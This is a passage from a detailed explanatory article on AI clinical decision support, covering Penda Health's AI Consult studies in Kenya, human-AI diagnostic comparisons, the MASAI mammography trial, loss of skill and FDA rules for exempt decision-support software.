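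The current version runs automatically whenever the clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on. The software sends the visit record so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own procedures and examples of what should receive each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

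| Colour | Meaning | On the screen | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, though she can open it |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave her plan as it was.

The model chooses the colour by following written instructions, not a probability or cost formula, so Penda has to rewrite the prompt to change the threshold. For example, Penda wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert. Early prompts also produced red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable but far too frequent for a busy clinic, so Penda made the prompt more lenient.

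The timing of the audit also took several attempts. Penda first considered running it only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda later added the green checkmark because clinicians were waiting in case an alert was coming. This explicit all-clear saves them time but may also encourage automation bias.

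### One consultation

A mother brings in a two-and-a-half-year-old child who has vomited four times. The clinical officer records no fever, cough or diarrhoea, finds an inflamed throat, and orders a blood count and a test for streptococcus A, the usual bacterial cause of a sore throat. The streptococcus test is negative, and the blood count shows a haemoglobin of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red cells, which together mean anaemia, often from a lack of iron. The officer enters acute bacterial tonsillitis as the only diagnosis.

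When the officer leaves that field, a red alert appears with both blood results, a note that the diagnosis does not account for them, and a suggestion to look for a cause such as iron deficiency or chronic disease. The officer adds iron deficiency anaemia and unspecified vomiting to the diagnoses.

The alert was useful because the child might otherwise have gone home with untreated anaemia. But it raised iron deficiency as a possibility to investigate, while the final record lists it as a diagnosis without any further test. Bacterial tonsillitis also stayed on the list. The negative test does not exclude other bacteria, but it was a reason to question that diagnosis, and the alert did not mention it. An officer who has just dealt with a red alert could easily assume that the rest of the note is sound.

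An alert can also send the clinician back to the patient for information that the notes lack. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the others are seldom wrong.

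### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits with clinicians who had the tool to 18,990 visits with clinicians who did not. The software ran the same audit for the second group but hid the results, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

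A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing about AI Consult. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

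The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The rates are high partly because the definition of error was broad. A treatment scored 2, which counted as an error, if the antibiotic was broader than necessary. A diagnosis got the same score if it was a catch-all such as "bacterial infection unspecified" when the notes supported a urinary infection.

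The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement probably obscured the difference between the groups rather than creating it.

The bigger problem is that they saw only the notes. A clinician who examines a child's chest but doesn't record it looks worse than one who records it. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Longer notes might explain some of the 32% fall in history-taking errors, where this problem matters most. They are a less likely explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

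The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had already audited the notes, so clinicians had in effect been writing for one.

OpenAI makes the model the tool uses. It also paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), it advised on the tool's further development as well. All but one of the study's 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The blinded ratings limit how far those interests could have influenced the results, but the two organisations with most to gain from favourable results controlled the study's design and emphasis. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* called the study one of the largest real-world tests of a language model in primary care, and cautioned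 that it had not completed peer review.

### Coaching and unresolved alerts

In the first month, clinicians received initial training but no further encouragement. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start, this rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts had made almost no difference.

In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, managers explained the tool's strengths and limits, and each clinician learned their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

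| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda was still fixing technical faults during the first month. Responses had slowed as more clinicians used the system, and red alerts did not appear reliably. The later figures therefore reflect a better tool as well as more willing users.

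Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts also has a risk, because they can clear a red alert by giving better care or by typing whatever clears it. In the group with the tool, the share of visits in which the audit's first result in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning. The share also fell for treatment alone, which supports their view, but some of the fall could come from a habit of recording what the software checks.

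The study also offers a rare measurement of what silence from an audit is worth. The physicians' error ratings can be compared with the last colour the audit gave in each category:

| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours distinguished better visits from worse ones for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Even so, a third of the treatments with a green checkmark contained an error by the physicians' standard.

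Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of which involved deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The audit had run in the background and produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. It had recommended oxygen, but this was in the first month, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. Penda found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three reports, the tool had failed to suggest something safer. One of these involved a woman in early pregnancy who received a drug she should not have taken.

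### The randomized trial

In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a more demanding test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They randomized 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had no role in it, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

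The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

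Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients seen with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 seen without it (2.0%). But after statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

### How the adjusted estimate can reverse the raw rates

The raw rates give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly against the tool. The adjusted estimate accounts for each patient's clinic and clinical officer, which differed considerably between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%, respectively.

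Such an imbalance can reverse a result. In an example with invented numbers, clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and most of the clinicians with the tool happen to work at clinic A.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

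The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within clinics removes the distortion. In the real trial, estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation, but each of those estimates was very uncertain. A few clinical officers with unusually high failure rates could have had a similar effect.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it does not show a benefit. Its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so chance could account for the whole difference. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. NPR reported the adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the number of patients whose treatment failed was slightly higher with the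 tool.

### How large a conclusive trial would be

Agweyu and colleagues had optimistically planned for the tool to halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the true effect is the 0.77 they estimated, a trial would need about 40,000 patients, according to a rough calculation using their own assumptions (an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and an allowance for similarity among patients of the same clinician). Detecting smaller effects or rarer outcomes would require many more. The article gives a figure of over 100,000 for events such as hospitalisation and death, and Bilal Mateen, its senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

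The small numbers also limit what the trial can show about safety. In the group with the tool, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to AI Consult. The abstract calls the tool safe, but the discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare harms or to establish that the groups were equally safe.

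### Better notes without better outcomes

The clearest gains were in the notes. The physician panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated those with the tool higher for diagnosis (adjusted odds ratio 1.74), completeness (1.68) and treatment plan (1.71). These ratios compare the odds of a better rating on a five-step scale, so 1.74 does not mean 74% more correct diagnoses.

One plausible reason patients did not measurably benefit is that most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a meaningful improvement in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly in such a setting.

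The 2025 study suggests how small the effect on patients might be. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most of these errors evidently did no harm that showed within two weeks. Suppose treatment errors cause half of all failures (an invented figure) and the tool prevents 13% of the errors. Failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to between 18 and 19, a difference too small for a trial of 9,000 patients to detect.

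The notes may also have improved more than the care. The software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so a panel grading a treatment plan may sometimes have been grading text that GPT-4o wrote. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific actions they examined. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it. The tool did not clearly improve diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children, or reduce unnecessary use of malaria drugs. Some of these groups were very small, with only about 30 malaria prescriptions on each side.

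Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of the record system, training and support.

The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It introduced no new incentives to follow the alerts, whereas in the 2025 study the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors became clear only once Penda was coaching clinicians. The two groups also worked side by side, and one clinician in the 2025 survey said that better notes had already had "a ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. The 2025 study ended four days before the trial began, so some officers in the control group may have brought habits from it.

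The outcome measure also has a weakness. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the drugs they expected. If a clinician rightly withholds an antibiotic and the patient returns a few days later still coughing, the trial could count that visit as a treatment failure.

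### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases (definitely in 49.4%, mostly in 42.4%), neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel then judged whether each clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified, and said yes in only 28.4% of cases. On its own, that figure looks like a verdict on the clinicians' competence. The article's diagram of these decisions breaks it down in a way that suggests something narrower:

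| Clinician's response | Alerts | Advice definitely or mostly safe | Advice neutral | Advice unsafe to some degree | Response justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 6 | 9 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 532 | 25 | 16 | 86 (15%) |
| Not followed | 232 | 206 | 9 | 17 | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 918 | 40 | 42 | 284 (28%) |

The panel nearly always approved when clinicians followed the advice in full and seldom approved when they followed only some or none of it. So in almost all of the 71.6% of responses judged unjustified, the clinician set aside some or all of the advice and the panel saw no good reason for it.

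If the panel was right, the clinics lost much of the tool's potential benefit at this step. Clinicians rejected 130 of the 494 pieces of advice in the highest category outright. But the rating may be low partly because the panel couldn't see everything the clinicians knew. A patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, and an officer with a full waiting room may not have written that down. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient could not keep tablets down. The panel also disapproved of 85% of partial responses, which is odd because an alert often lists several suggestions and choosing among them is part of a reviewer's job.

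Clinicians showed some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe, rejecting 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice. They still followed 25 of the 42 unsafe pieces at least in part, though a partial response may have left out the dangerous element. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), which examined an earlier version of AI Consult, also found that clinicians took up harmful and beneficial advice unevenly. Their changes fully removed the risk in the original note in only 12.1% of the consultations in which they amended their notes.

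Penda could find out how many of the rejections were sound by asking clinicians for a short reason whenever they leave a red alert unresolved. Clinicians would then have to type more during consultations that last about 11 minutes.

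## What the clinician's review adds

The physicians who judged Penda's red alerts thought clinicians should have followed most of the advice they set aside. If the physicians were right, some patients would have done better had clinicians been unable to overrule the AI. The workflow makes sense only if a clinician's review improves on the AI's draft, and researchers disagree about when it does. Some point to tests in which AI alone matched or beat clinicians who were using it. Others reply that those tests leave out much of what a clinician knows and does.

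### Physicians with AI and AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial, run in late 2023, in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The Everett trial later reused these cases. Half the physicians could consult GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on each case three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand.

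| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians who could also use GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, a difference well within the range of chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30).

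Many of the physicians may never have seen an answer as good as the one the researchers' prompt produced, because they had no training in writing prompts and could use the chatbot as little as they liked. The result therefore does not show that they saw correct answers and rejected them. As in the Everett trial, most of the points also went to plausible alternatives and the evidence on each. A language model can list these quickly, while a physician with an hour for six cases may not write down everything she considered. Every physician in the Everett trial received a full analysis, and those who used the AI scored within a few points of the AI alone, so part of the gap in 2023 probably came from how physicians used the chatbot.

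### Human-AI combinations across many fields

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a preprint by the same researchers, repeated the exercise for generative AI and covers 420 papers.

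Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

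Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks on which an AI was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

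As AI becomes more accurate than clinicians at diagnosing from a written file, a clinician who reviews the AI's diagnosis from the same file becomes more likely to make it less accurate.

The comparison in the second row is demanding, however, because a hospital does not know in advance whether its clinicians or its AI will do better, and because the better of two measured scores is more likely to include some luck. Most of the experiments were not medical. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

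Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that people should stop working with AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

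### Comparisons on real patients' records

Written cases may make an AI look better than it is because somebody has already selected the relevant facts. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) therefore included the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Two senior physicians and o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that now has successors, each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source.

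| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, when the file contained much more information, its lead had shrunk to two patients. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. An earlier version of the article was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but the published title omits "superhuman".

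A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. Bao and colleagues report that four physicians in the earlier MIRA study correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 real admissions, while Decision2Care scored 84.6% after adjustment to the same mix of diseases. The conditions in the two studies were not identical.

Neither comparison measured what happens when a physician reviews the AI's answer. A less accurate reviewer can still help if she makes different mistakes. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients, and the better physician found it in 42. These totals don't show how many of the 25 patients o1 missed were among her 42. The number could be anywhere from zero, if o1 also got all 42 right, to 25, if she and o1 never missed the same patient. To correct o1's errors as a reviewer, she would also need to know when to trust her own diagnosis over the AI's.

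The same article also reports scores for physicians who did use AI, on five written cases about what to do next for a patient. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41% and physicians without it scored 34%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that doctors may have deferred to the AI without noticing. That would explain why the first two scores are so close, but physicians could also have corrected some of GPT-4's answers and made others worse. o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 89% on these cases. The critical letter in allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* disputes that o1-preview's 55-point lead over unaided physicians reflects better reasoning.

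### What the written file leaves out

Several researchers who praised the work of Brodeur and colleagues also rejected the idea that AI could replace emergency doctors. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that emergency care includes physical examination, coordinating a team and taking responsibility for the outcome. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist at the University of Birmingham, said that two patients with very similar medical facts may need different treatment. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh wants hospitals to test these systems as second opinions rather than replacements. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London objected that the model received only text and had no access to scans, heart tracings or the patient.

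The researchers who ran the studies largely agree. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often more about who needs treatment first and where to send them than about the exact diagnosis. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their trial as support for AI diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had selected and summarized the facts in each case. The argument for replacing clinicians is therefore mostly an inference from their results. Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to stating it when they write that, on the measures studied, using a person alone or an AI alone would have been better than combining them.

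These objections show that patients need clinicians, but not that a clinician's review improves the AI's diagnosis. A clinician could examine the patient, enter the findings, leave the diagnosis to the AI and then discuss treatment with the patient. Responsibility is also a separate matter, since a hospital might require a doctor's signature even where the signature does not make the diagnosis more accurate.

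Review is more likely to help when the clinician adds something the AI did not have. The clinician who saw the woman with a cough learned of the knee operation by asking, not by rereading the file.

Missing context can also distort the comparison between Decision2Care's treatment choices and those of doctors. Decision2Care chose to remove the appendix in all 147 patients whose appendicitis it diagnosed correctly, while the hospital recorded the operation in 92.5% of them. Some of the remaining patients may have refused surgery or been too frail for it. Reviewers using a fixed guideline judged that 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions followed it, compared with 81.4% of the care documented on the first day. Doctors who departed from the guideline may have made a mistake or responded sensibly to something that nobody wrote down.

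Replacing clinician review with AI is more practical when one image contains most of the information needed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist rereading the image. In a trial of 900 people, the system detected 87.2% of those with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

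### When review improves accuracy

The dispute comes down to three quantities. Two of them, c and h, come from the cost formula for flags: the clinician corrects a share c of the AI's errors and spoils a share h of its right answers. If e is the AI's error rate, her review changes accuracy by

net gain = ec − (1 − e)h

The first term is the errors the clinician removes, and the second is the errors she adds. The gain is positive when e exceeds h / (c + h), which is the earlier threshold for raising a flag if her time is given no weight.

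Suppose that the clinician corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers. These values are assumptions, not measurements. Applied to Decision2Care's deferral test, they give:

| Cases reviewed | AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 546 | 13.0% | 28.4 | 23.8 | +0.9 points |
| 277 flagged | 24.2% | 26.8 | 10.5 | +5.9 points |
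| 269 retained | 1.5% | 1.6 | 13.3 | −4.3 points |

Reviewing only the flagged cases would raise accuracy across all 546 cases from 87% to 90%. Reviewing every case would raise it to just under 88%, because review would make the retained cases less accurate and cancel most of the benefit. In this example, the flags help both by directing the clinician to doubtful answers and by keeping her away from answers that are nearly always right.

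The result is sensitive to h. If the clinician wrongly changed 6% of right answers instead of 5%, reviewing all cases would bring no gain. To improve the retained cases while correcting 40% of the errors in them, she would have to wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of the right answers. As an AI's error rate falls, its reviewers must become more reluctant to change its answers if they are to help.

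The bird and hotel experiments show roughly how widely the two quantities can vary. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both. People raised accuracy from 73% to 90% on birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On hotel reviews they lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%, so they must have spoiled at least 5.5% of its right answers. In medicine, physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better, but after reading the AI's answers, physicians in the Everett trial improved their own far more often than they harmed them.

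The values of c and h are also unlikely to be the same for flagged and retained cases. A clinician who sees that the AI is confident may leave more right answers alone and also miss more wrong ones.

A more serious weakness is that the formula counts every error equally. Errors in retained cases may be the most harmful, since a confident diagnosis can end the search for another cause and no clinician looks at the case again. With the assumed values, reviewing the retained cases would spoil about eight correct answers for each error it corrected. Review would still be worthwhile if the typical error it corrected would have done more than eight times as much harm as the typical error it introduced. A missed clot in the lung could easily do that much more harm than an unnecessary scan.

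A hospital could also limit what the clinician may change in retained cases. She might be allowed to order a further test or ask for a second opinion, but not to replace the diagnosis based only on her own judgement of the same file. This limit would probably reduce h more than c, though some patients would have unnecessary tests.

### Breast screening with one or two radiologists

The strongest evidence for adjusting the amount of human review to an AI's score comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that the AI scored each examination in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

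*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Lancet*, gives the trial's final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, which the researchers had reported earlier.

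| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. The trial therefore found more cancers with much less reading and no increase in false alarms.

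The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on interval cancers, and it succeeded, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although Live Science reported that it had. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so many of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared later or never.

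The most relevant finding for the workflow is that a hospital can reduce review of cases with low AI scores without a measurable loss. But MASAI reduced review from two people to one, while a retained case in Decision2Care's test had no reviewer. ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, provides some evidence about removing human review entirely. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found almost as many cancers in that study as standard reading (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

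A low score does not rule out cancer, either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past mammograms with the AI version used in MASAI and a newer one. Only about 45% of the interval cancers had received the top score at screening. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would have read the rest. Some of those cancers may have been invisible at the time, so a second radiologist might not have found them.

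Written reasoning differs from screening in ways that make the result hard to transfer:

- A mammogram poses one main question, while a reasoning record can contain a wrong fact, a missing diagnosis and an unsafe order at once.
- The radiologist sees the same image as the AI. A clinician who reads a reasoning record sees what the AI chose to include, unless she opens the file.
- A tissue sample can usually confirm a suspected cancer, but physicians often disagree about whether a treatment plan contains an error.
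- Interval cancers give a screening programme a count of what it may have missed. Few clinics track whether a patient's diagnosis changes after a visit.

A hospital could copy MASAI's method by following patients after the visit and counting how many diagnoses later change, separately for flagged and retained cases. This would work for appendicitis, which soon becomes obvious, but less well for diseases that take years to develop.

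Sánchez concludes more broadly that AI has improved clinicians' performance in detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about open-ended diagnosis is based on the trial by Goh and colleagues. The Everett trial gives some reason to think a better-designed system can help, although it had no separate control group.

### Loss of skill

A clinician's ability to correct the AI may also change as she uses it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI that marks possible growths on the screen helps doctors find adenomas in more patients while it is running. Sánchez cites one randomized trial in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it, and another in which the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

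A 2025 study measured how well doctors who had become used to such a system performed colonoscopies without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

The main objection is that the study compared two periods without randomizing anyone. The patients may have differed between the periods, or doctors may have been busier in the second. If doctors could choose when to use the AI, they may also have kept it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Sánchez treats findings from such designs as signals for further research and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

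Even if AI caused the fall, doctors may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a marker on the screen, not because they had lost skill. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing both groups repeatedly without it.

It is uncertain whether diagnostic reasoning would decline in the same way. The colonoscopy study was the only one of the nine main studies Sánchez appraised that measured skill after exposure to AI, and it concerned spotting growths on a screen. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their pooled experiments do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

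The possibility matters because the workflow depends on clinicians who can find the AI's errors, yet may give them less practice at diagnosing without it. Suppose that after some years the share of errors they correct falls from 40% to 30%, and the share of right answers they spoil rises from 5% to 6%. With Decision2Care's error rates, the gain from reviewing flagged cases would fall from 5.9 points to 2.7. Reviewing all cases would lower accuracy by 1.3 points instead of raising it by 0.9. (The changes in c and h are invented.)

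Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced doctors, because someone who always starts from an AI's list of diagnoses might never learn to produce one. Asking trainees to write their own diagnosis first would preserve some practice. A hospital could also have all its clinicians diagnose a sample of cases without AI each year. If it repeated its tests with planted errors too, it could see whether clinicians' ability to diagnose unaided and their ability to catch the AI's mistakes were declining together.

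## Responsibility and the law

A clinician's review can change how the law treats the software, even if the review does not make a diagnosis more accurate. In the United States, a program that lets clinicians check its advice may not be regulated as a medical device. In the European Union, the software must allow human oversight as well as meet the device rules. If a patient is injured, a court will also consider how the clinician used the AI's advice.

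### The US test for exempt software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets those criteria.

| To be exempt, the software must | Example that fits | Example that does not |
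|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments | Using a radiologist's written report | Analysing the scan itself |
| Work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines | A single blood glucose result | Continuous readings from a glucose monitor |
| Support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | A ranked list of treatment options | Recommendations to patients |
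| Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software | Treatment options shown with the matching guideline and any missing data | An alarm for stroke or sepsis |

Software has to meet all four criteria, so a clinician's review is not enough by itself. AeroSpectra Sentinel, the asthma prototype, would probably count as a device because it analyses breathing sounds, however carefully a doctor checked its report. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. Both analyse images, so they are devices. The FDA has given them "breakthrough" status, which helps a product through development and review but is not an approval.

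### Reviewing the basis for a recommendation

The requirement for independent review is the most relevant to this workflow. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the data the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. For each patient, the software should also show what is known and unknown, including missing data, as a flag such as "recent surgery not recorded" does. The 2026 revision adds that developers should avoid overloading clinicians and put the information most relevant to the decision first.

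This criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to do. The FDA does not require a trial showing that clinicians catch the software's errors. At a March 2026 town hall, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that a function based on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. He had no specific usability test to recommend, though the agency may ask for usability evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies.

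The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. This is straightforward for a rule-based program, but a language model's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its answer, and the guidance does not resolve this problem. A developer could argue that the "basis" for a recommendation means the clinical evidence, which a clinician can check whether or not it influenced the model. This reading is reasonable because the clinician's task is to judge the recommendation, but it would let a model qualify even if it had merely repeated the clinician's own suspicion and found evidence to support it.

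### Time-critical decisions and single recommendations

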